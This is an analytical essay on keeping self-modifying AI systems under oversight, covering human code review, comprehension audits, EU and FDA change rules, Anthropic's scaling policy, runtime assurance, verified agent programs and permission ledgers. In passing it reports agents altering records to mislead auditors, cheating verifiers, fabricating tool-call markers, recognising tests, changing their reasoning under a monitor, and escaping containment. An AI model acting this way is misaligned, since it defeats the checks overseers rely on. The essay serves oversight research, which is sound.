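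A human audit can expose a badly wrong judge with only a few checks. If someone had checked two of the 699 supposed successes in SEAR, chosen at random, the chance of finding both correct would have been less than 1 per cent. But if only 1 per cent of a verifier's passes are wrong, an auditor must check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake. Audits can also show which part of a judge to distrust. *RUIBench* compared its automatic checks with labels that people had verified, and the two agreed on 97.3 per cent of grasps but only 80 per cent of placements.

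Tests that people have reviewed can also be wrong. *Veritas* reports that 26 of 500 expert-reviewed benchmark tasks still had tests that accepted incorrect code a year later. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored robot attempts with more carefully verified checkers, and some verdicts changed on each of the three benchmarks. Auditors should therefore check the original recordings of what happened as well as the test result. The system must not be able to alter those recordings, or an edit like agent 114's could mislead auditors too.

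## Human review and the rules for changed systems

The sixth assumption is that people can understand a change before it takes effect. This helps only if reviewers have time to examine the change, enough knowledge to see what it does, and the authority to stop it. In the file-tool example, reading the edit takes a few minutes, but seeing the danger requires knowing that a folder may move between two writes. Spotting the danger doesn't help if the edited tool is already running or if the reviewer can only offer advice.

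### Review when AI writes most of the code

The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

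The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
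| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Because the total number of requests tripled, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these requests carefully, but the pattern suggests that they had a fixed amount of close attention and approved much of the extra work without reading it closely.

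Other studies seem to disagree about how closely people review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most of the open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. These findings are compatible if reviewers work harder on the AI-written code they examine and leave much of the rest unreviewed.

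The volume at AI companies is probably greater. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes a day on one colleague's code in 2024 would now need 15 hours at the same reviewing speed.

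### What merge and revert rates leave out

The usual indicators of quality changed little at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Within two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

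Merge and revert rates are weak evidence that people understood the changes. A merge shows only that a change passed the required checks, which had become more automated. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose that 4 per cent of changes are faulty and engineers revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2 per cent. If the share of faulty changes doubles, and engineers who know the code less well revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2 per cent.

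The figures don't include faults that have not yet caused trouble. The stored permission check described earlier would have merged cleanly and stayed in place until the rules changed. He and colleagues add that the company may have used AI for safer changes, and that rapid growth in new code dilutes the share of reverts.

In randomized experiments, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average saved no significant amount of time. The result may not hold for an engineer reviewing a familiar program. It may be more relevant when an AI system proposes an unfamiliar architecture or training method, because even experienced engineers would have to learn it.

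### Auditing people's understanding

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose making human understanding a condition for continuing the work. Their audit would proceed as follows:

1. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to the way a company trains its models, and studies it.
2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.
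3. Between them, they must show a thorough understanding of the design and of how the implementation behaves, and good familiarity with the results. They need not explain the model's internal workings any better than the rest of the field can.
4. If they fail, they stop the work, and any release that depends on it, until they have put the problem right. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release and must roll back what it has released.

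The proposal responds to a gap in how companies describe supervision. When Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task, it means that Claude completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the output. They quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote of having no choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the first copy's output, although people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. This is the same shift that He and colleagues measured elsewhere, though one researcher's remark is not a measure of a company's practice.

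Auditing a sample takes little time but limits what the audits can establish. If staff do not understand a fifth of their contributions, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one such contribution. If they do not understand 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. The audits could therefore reveal a general decline in understanding, but a good record would not show that staff understood any particular change. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output rose and human review comments per line fell in open-source AI projects, which supports their account of the problem more than their proposed solution.

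### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations and can interrupt them. Bodkin and colleagues note that lawmakers did not specify how much understanding is enough.

The Act also determines when a changed system needs a new assessment. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that meets two conditions:

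- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The definition of "substantial modification" does not depend on who made the change, so an agent's edit to its own code counts just as an engineer's would.

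Under Article 43(4), when a system keeps learning in use, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The exemption therefore depends on how precisely the provider can describe those changes before they happen.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

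The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out this idea in more detail for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. The plan should have three parts, according to the guidance for AI-enabled devices that the agency finalized in December 2024.

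In the first part, the manufacturer describes the specific modifications and says whether the device will make them automatically and whether they will apply to every device or vary between sites. The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the new version and install it. The manufacturer sets the criteria for passing before anyone has seen the results. If an update doesn't meet them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the update. The third part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

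The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Any change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer will usually need a new submission to revise the plan itself, too.

### One self-modifying agent under both sets of rules

Suppose an agent in a hospital's emergency department reads head scans and moves patients with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue. It retrains its model every month on new scans and can edit its own code. The manufacturer planned the retraining from the start. Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a protected set of test scans before it replaces the old one.

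| What the agent does | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains as planned and passes the test | Not a substantial modification | No new submission |
| Rewrites its image-preparation code to run faster | New assessment if the edit affects compliance | Outside the plan, so a new submission if the edit could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Starts to look for blocked arteries as well | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | New submission |
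| Lowers the pass mark for retraining to 90 per cent | Loses the exemption for planned changes, so a new assessment if compliance is affected | New submission, because the plan has changed |

The planned retraining works well under both regimes because the manufacturer knew in advance what would change and how to test it. The faster code in the second row is more difficult, since it might also crop the edge of some scans and hide small bleeds there. Someone must work out whether the edit affects safety before they can tell whether the law requires a new assessment, and reviewers may lack the understanding to do this. The manufacturer could avoid the problem by blocking every unplanned edit until a person has examined it, but it would lose most of the speed that self-modification offers.

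Listing more planned changes would help only up to a point. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers had not listed its useful edits, and the FDA expects planned modifications to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. The rules therefore suit a system that repeats a known kind of update better than one that invents its own.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate provisions of the AI Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider. Under this test, the company takes on those duties if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's compute threshold for the relevant class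 of model.

When the original developer continues to train a model after its first large training run, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's life cycle rather than as a new model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

A compute test is easy to apply but is a poor measure of how much a self-modifying agent has changed. If training a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, anyone modifying it would need to use more than 10²⁵ operations to reach the threshold. Rewriting an agent's scaffold involves no training, so every edit the Darwin Gödel Machine made would count as zero.

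Bodkin and colleagues observe that rules triggered by public release do not cover the risks from models that companies use internally before release, including for AI research. US bank regulators expect banks to validate their models and keep records of problems, but their 2026 revision of this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Developers' own policies cover some of this internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research and development that the company can meet in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

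- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

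Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If progress normally multiplies some measure by g in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by g². In Anthropic's example, a ninefold annual improvement becomes an 81-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and alignment assessments that test its own auditing methods. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, and should consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations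 unilaterally.

The authority to stop is the weakest part of this arrangement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the older policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic replaced that commitment because it thought a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The argument is serious, but under the new policy, crossing the threshold brings more monitoring and reporting without obliging the company to stop training.

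### The risk report and the prospectus

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". It was less confident in this rating than before, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

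METR examined a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR's estimates are too uncertain for a figure of 1.97 to show whether the company's speed-up was above or below 2.

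Anthropic then changed its position over about two weeks, in successive versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying in the 10 November amendment that it had determined "that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which draws on Gizmodo, also reports that the 10 November version treats the threshold as met.

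A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which states that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the expected pace of research. According to the card, the model also does not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

Acting on expectations makes sense, because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is over. But outsiders cannot check the decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic removed material from METR's public assessment, including forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus does not identify the models concerned. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the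 company stands against its policy.

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that as Claude speeds up the company's work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which any group of people might then find difficult to understand and control. More time for review would not necessarily solve that problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called having AI design its successor with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to ..." in an essay of 30 November, quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks today's AI cannot do this but may be able to soon.

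### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. Safety cases are usually made later, for a finished system that examiners can test. A case for more training has to cover a model that does not exist yet. It can draw on tests of the partly trained model, forecasts of what further training will add, and the security of the computers where the model runs. Anthropic was late to recognize its own acceleration, which suggests that the forecasts are the least reliable of these.

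If a run continues unless somebody objects, it can go ahead because an overloaded reviewer didn't respond. Stopping the run until the developer has made a safety case prevents this. That benefit depends on a judge who can reject the case, and on people who understand the evidence in it, much of which AI systems may have produced. Bodkin and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case showing that control measures make it acceptable to deploy a powerful model that might be misaligned.

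### Slowing change to the pace of review

Amodei argued in September that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities and use the time gained wisely (quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). In a November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also barred each new model that advances the frontier from research on more capable models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

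A fixed wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. It also limits how quickly models can succeed one another. Even if training took no time, a series in which each model helped build the next could produce at most about 26 models a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. The wait does not limit how much can change from one model to the next, and older models could keep working in the meantime.

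Critics doubt that the voluntary version means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. A legal requirement with independent inspectors would address much of this criticism. But everything would then depend on the regulator, and large companies with many lawyers could shape the rules to keep out competitors, an objection Freedom Bunker attributes to the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam.

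Competition is the main practical obstacle. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's prospectus presents using AI to build better AI as central to the company's business, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do this. A firm in that position can accept a short wait on its own but has a strong reason to want everyone else bound by a longer one.

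### Letting AI do more of the reviewing

The alternative is to speed up review. People never read every line carefully even when they wrote all the code, and an AI reviewer can examine every change at any hour. If it handles routine edits, people can concentrate on the few changes that affect training, permissions or tests. The best evidence for this view comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, which tripled its output and moved most review to AI without a visible rise in reverts.

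However, in the same study, automation did not lead the typical reviewer to comment on more changes, and the share of changes that received a human comment fell by almost half. Reviewers may have used their three comments a month on the most important changes, but the study does not establish that. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

A test that Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming could provide better evidence. A company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments or otherwise subvert the company's research, and counts how often its ordinary oversight catches the attempts. Repeating the test as the volume of code grows would show whether AI-assisted review keeps up, at least for the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to try. The company would also need comprehension audits, because an AI reviewer could catch every planted fault while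 the staff who approve the changes understand them less and less.

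## Checks that stay valid when the system inside changes

If staff understand less and less of what they approve, they need some checks that work without that understanding. A lift's emergency brake, for example, grips the rails when the cabin moves too fast, whatever software controls the motor. Engineers can therefore replace that software without rechecking the brake. They would need to recheck it if they made the cabin heavier, because the brake's design assumes a maximum weight.

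A check stays valid through an internal change as long as the argument for it doesn't depend on how the system works inside and the system can't alter the check or the information it uses. Several methods described earlier fail one of these conditions. A probe depends on what the numbers in one model mean. The distance-based verifier depends on the model's list of weights, and its distance is undefined between models with different architectures. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector of fabricated tool calls didn't depend on the model's weights, but the agent's code wrote the markers that the detector looked for.

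### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance checks a system's actions while it operates and overrides those that could lead to harm. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s for industrial control. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which does the job well but which nobody has verified;
- a baseline controller, which is simple enough to verify and keeps the system safe, perhaps at the cost of getting little done;
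- a decision module, which determines which of the two is in control.

The decision module has to act before the system is about to break a rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The module has to switch to that controller while the system is still in one of these states.

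Suppose a driverless van approaches a wall at v = 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by at least b = 5 metres per second every second, and its engine can speed it up by at most a = 2. The decision module runs every T = 0.1 seconds. It assumes that the advanced controller will accelerate as hard as possible until the next check and that the baseline controller will then brake. The van would need

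vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 1.01 + 10.40 ≈ 11.4 metres.

The advanced controller stays in control if the wall is at least that far away; otherwise, the baseline controller brakes immediately. Braking from 10 metres per second takes 10 metres, and the previous check ensured that at least that much room would remain.

The calculation uses facts about the engine and the brakes but none about the advanced controller, so that controller could be a neural network or a newly installed successor. Hobbs and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers can change the advanced controller without repeating the verification. They add that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, but that some confidence in the controller is still needed.

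Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before a collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the "advanced controller" in this case, and the system did not need any information about why the pilot had stopped responding. One rescue is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator.

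The baseline controller doesn't have to be verified in advance either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can safely stay, such as parked at the roadside.
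3. The decision module simulates the plan, allowing for every disturbance in its model.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise it continues with the last safe plan it stored.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the module only replaces it with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. In a self-modifying system, both controllers may therefore change as long as the decision module stays correct. In simulation, neural networks caused a collision when they flew a group of F-16s directly, but with the decision module in place they brought 15 aircraft through the same manoeuvre 1,500 feet apart. A module that rejected every new plan would also be correct, so the theorem doesn't show that the system will do useful work.

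All of this depends on an accurate model of the physical system. If rain reduces the van's braking to 4 metres per second every second, the van needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall even though it passed every check. A successor could cause the same accident without touching the safety code, for example by loading the van more heavily. The checks must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the safety controller or the decision module, which breaks the guarantee.

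The method is much harder to apply to an agent that works with software and people. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) finds that even for physical systems, the choice of switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the safe controller can recover. Engineers have no formula, like the one for a vehicle's braking distance, for how close a coding agent is to leaking a password. Stopping the agent halfway through a change to a customer database may also do more damage than letting it finish. Runtime assurance still works for actions with clear limits. For example, a simple program can refuse payments above a certain amount.

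### Code that comes with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 for programs that run inside an operating system. The operating system publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run a program there submits it with a proof that it obeys the policy, and a small checker tests the proof against the code. Necula and Lee tried this with programs that sort network traffic. The checker tested each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the programs then ran without further safety checks.

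The check still works even if the producer is careless, hostile or far more capable than the checker, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. If the producer changes the program, the new version needs its own proof. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for programs written with a proof in mind.

Nobody can write such a proof about the whole behaviour of a large language model. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, instead prove properties of the program around the model while assuming nothing about what the model will produce. In their system, a language model writes an agent's program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may call a model only through a wrapper with a contract, which is a condition that every output must meet. The wrapper follows these steps:

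1. It asks the model for an output.
2. It returns the output if it meets the contract.
3. If not, it tells the model which conditions failed and asks again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback program that Dafny has already proved will meet the contract.

Every result has therefore either passed the check or come from the verified fallback. Dafny uses these contracts to prove that the whole program f meets its specification:

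for all θ and x, if Φ(x) then Ψ(x, f_θ(x)).

Here θ is any setting of the models' weights, x is an input, Φ is the condition on valid inputs, and Ψ is the condition the result must meet. Because the proof covers every θ, fine-tuning cannot invalidate it.

One of the tasks was to add annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier could prove it correct. Agents can cheat by altering the program until the proof succeeds, so the contract required the output to be the original program with only annotations added. The fallback returned the original program unchanged, which satisfies the contract but usually doesn't complete the task.

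The table compares the system with a version that searched for agents in the same way but without the formal constraints. The constrained system had no violations on any task.

| Task | Violations without constraints | Success without constraints | Success with constraints | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 5.1% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | 7.9% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
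| Retail customer service | 10.3% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | 25.5% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

Success rose because the constraints ruled out shortcuts and forced the search to find programs that did the task properly. The extra time was modest. Annotating a program from the first collection took 18.2 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for a language model alone.

In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues changed the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 53.2 to 66.0 per cent, and there were no violations before or after. The test set had only about 50 questions, but the guarantee rests on the proof, and the experiment mainly confirms that the program behaves as the proof predicts. The same argument should cover a replacement model with a different architecture, because the wrapper treats all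 text it receives as untrusted.

For the proof, Banerjee and colleagues assume that the library functions do what their contracts state and have no side effects, and that the translation from Dafny into Python is correct. In customer service, the contract relies on a separate program that checks each proposed action against company policy. If that program omits a rule about refunds, the agent can break the rule and still count as verified.

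A contract also doesn't guarantee that the agent does its job well. Nearly half of the airline requests remained unresolved even though every action complied with the policy. If a successor model were worse at meeting the contract, the wrapper would use the fallback more often, and the airline fallback resolves only 5.4 per cent of requests by itself. The agent would still comply but would help very few customers, and the company would need to track the fallback rate to notice.

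### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance from a program's outputs to an AI system's effects on the world. It calls for a world model, which describes mathematically what the system's actions may cause; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation. This is the usual scheme of system, environment and property, with the environment enlarged to include whatever the AI might affect.

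The approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret it. As in proof-carrying code, people would need to trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be just a few hundred lines long.

One of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification might be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model would need to describe only the machine. If the proof covered every possible order, it would hold no matter which AI system placed the orders.

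A proof about the world is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 37 per cent if the error probability ε is 1 in 1,000 per step, and 99.9 per cent if it is 1 in a million. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would therefore need an extremely accurate world model, and somebody would have to justify the value of ε.

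The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple's employer at the time of the paper, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. Progress since 2024 has been greatest where the world model can be small. SEVerA, a separate project, has a specification and a verifier that work on real tasks, but its annotation task needs almost no model of the outside world. For richer environments, learned world models that people can analyse formally are still a vision, according to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026). The paper cites encouraging results on parts of the problem, such as learning a model whose error researchers can measure.

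The main objection is that open-ended work has no adequate world model or specification. A model of the economy, or of how a customer will react to advice, would have to cover human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier could require safety in every case. This is sound, but a wide enough range will include someone misusing almost any advice, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

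They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that could do harm, which may take a far more complete model.

Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that a system strongly optimized for a proxy measure may satisfy it without being safe. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too. That is partly true, but a human reviewer, unlike a proof checker, can object to a harm that nobody wrote down. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help write specifications and world models, which could bring back the shared errors that arise when AI helps build its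 own evaluator.

The objection therefore holds for a general assistant today but not for a DNA synthesizer. For systems between the two, a developer can sometimes narrow the task enough to write a specification for it, though this makes the system less general.

### Testing every version again

Behavioural tests require neither a world model nor knowledge of the system's architecture, so the same procedure can be used on a transformer, a model with latent reasoning or an entirely new design.

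Wei and colleagues derive their acceptance rule for an agent whose scaffold changes while its model stays fixed. An examiner could also apply the same calculation to a new model, again using fresh tasks and scoring that the candidate cannot modify. The result would still cover only the kinds of task in the sample.

Safety tests are seriously limited when a successor has new abilities that they do not cover. Suppose a company does not test whether its coding agent will break into other computers, because the old model could not do it. The new model can, and it passes every test. Examiners can search for new abilities before they choose the safety tests, but they may not think to look for the right ones. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT underwent months of evaluation, and that users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

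A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes none of the tests, the chance that it passes 500 of them without breaking the rule is less than 1 per cent. If it recognizes nine in ten, the chance is about 61 per cent. The examiner's calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real tasks, which is false when it recognizes the tests.

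AI models can often tell when they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use well above chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In the same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that awareness of being evaluated made reasoning models less likely to take covert actions against their instructions. More recently, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could shorten its reasoning when told of a monitor, which shows a current model responding to the conditions of a test.

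These results show that examiners have to measure evaluation awareness again for each successor, because a more capable model may detect clues that its predecessor missed. They do not show that models usually hide bad behaviour from examiners. In OpenAI's case the testers announced the monitor, and a model can behave better in a test without intending to deceive anyone. Examiners can make tests more realistic by reusing past customer requests, but they still have to replace the real bank account with a simulated one, and the model may detect the simulation.

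### Permissions and isolation

Permissions limit what an agent may do, and isolation limits what it can reach. An agent without the password to the payment system cannot send money through it, whichever model the agent runs on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same idea in runtime assurance as separating capability from authority, meaning that the advanced controller can propose any action but needs permission to carry it out.

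Self-modification complicates even this, because one agent can become several. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. Each looks harmless on its own, so a system that examines them separately gives both the original's permissions, and together they can spend 200 units. Restoring an old version can cause a similar problem if it also restores money that version had already spent.

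Their solution keeps a ledger and a broker outside everything the agent can change. The ledger treats each version as new, even if its code is identical to an earlier one, and divides the remaining allowance among the successors. A candidate stays in quarantine until independent evidence supports it. The ledger then retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never use the allowance at the same time. The broker checks each protected action against the ledger. If people withdraw the original agent's authority, its descendants lose theirs too, including any that were offline at the time.

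Zhu and Wang prove that the scheme preserves these limits, provided every protected action passes through the broker. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, including when they connected it to a Darwin Gödel Machine agent with a modified editing tool. The cases test whether the program follows its own rules, not whether a determined attacker could get around it. The prototype also doesn't authenticate who sends a request, which a real deployment would have to do. Even a perfect broker wouldn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions, for example by spending its 100 units on something harmful.

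The van's brakes stay just as effective when the controller becomes more intelligent, but a software boundary may not. A sandbox that held one model may have a flaw that a successor with better programming skills can find. The successor might also persuade an employee to grant it access. Several times in 2026, AI agents at leading developers reached outside systems from environments that were supposed to contain them.

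The argument for isolation does not depend on the system's architecture, but it does assume that the system cannot break out. A thousand failed escape attempts by the old model do not show that its successor would also fail. The other approaches rely on the same assumption, because a successor that gained control of the computer running a decision module, proof checker or test could alter the result. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the isolation boundary small enough to verify formally, as engineers did with the seL4 microkernel, and by putting it on separate hardware. They still need to have each more capable model attack the boundary before they rely on it.

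### An agent that changes its model overnight

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. It drives the carts, approves refunds, plans where to store goods and writes to customers. It then replaces its model with a more capable one that has a different architecture. The company had set up a check on each task for the old model.

| Check | After the replacement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex controller on the carts | Holds without new work | The new model loads the carts more heavily, so they take longer to stop |
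| Refund program with a proof that covers any model output | Holds without new work | The contract omits a rule, or the program uses its fallback for most requests |
| Verifier that compares storage plans with a model of the warehouse | Holds, because it checks each new plan | The new model uses equipment in a way that the world model does not cover |
| Behavioural tests of the whole agent | Lapse until someone repeats them | The new model has untested abilities or recognizes the tests |
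| Permissions and isolation | Hold if the new version inherits only the unused allowance | The new model finds a flaw in the boundary |

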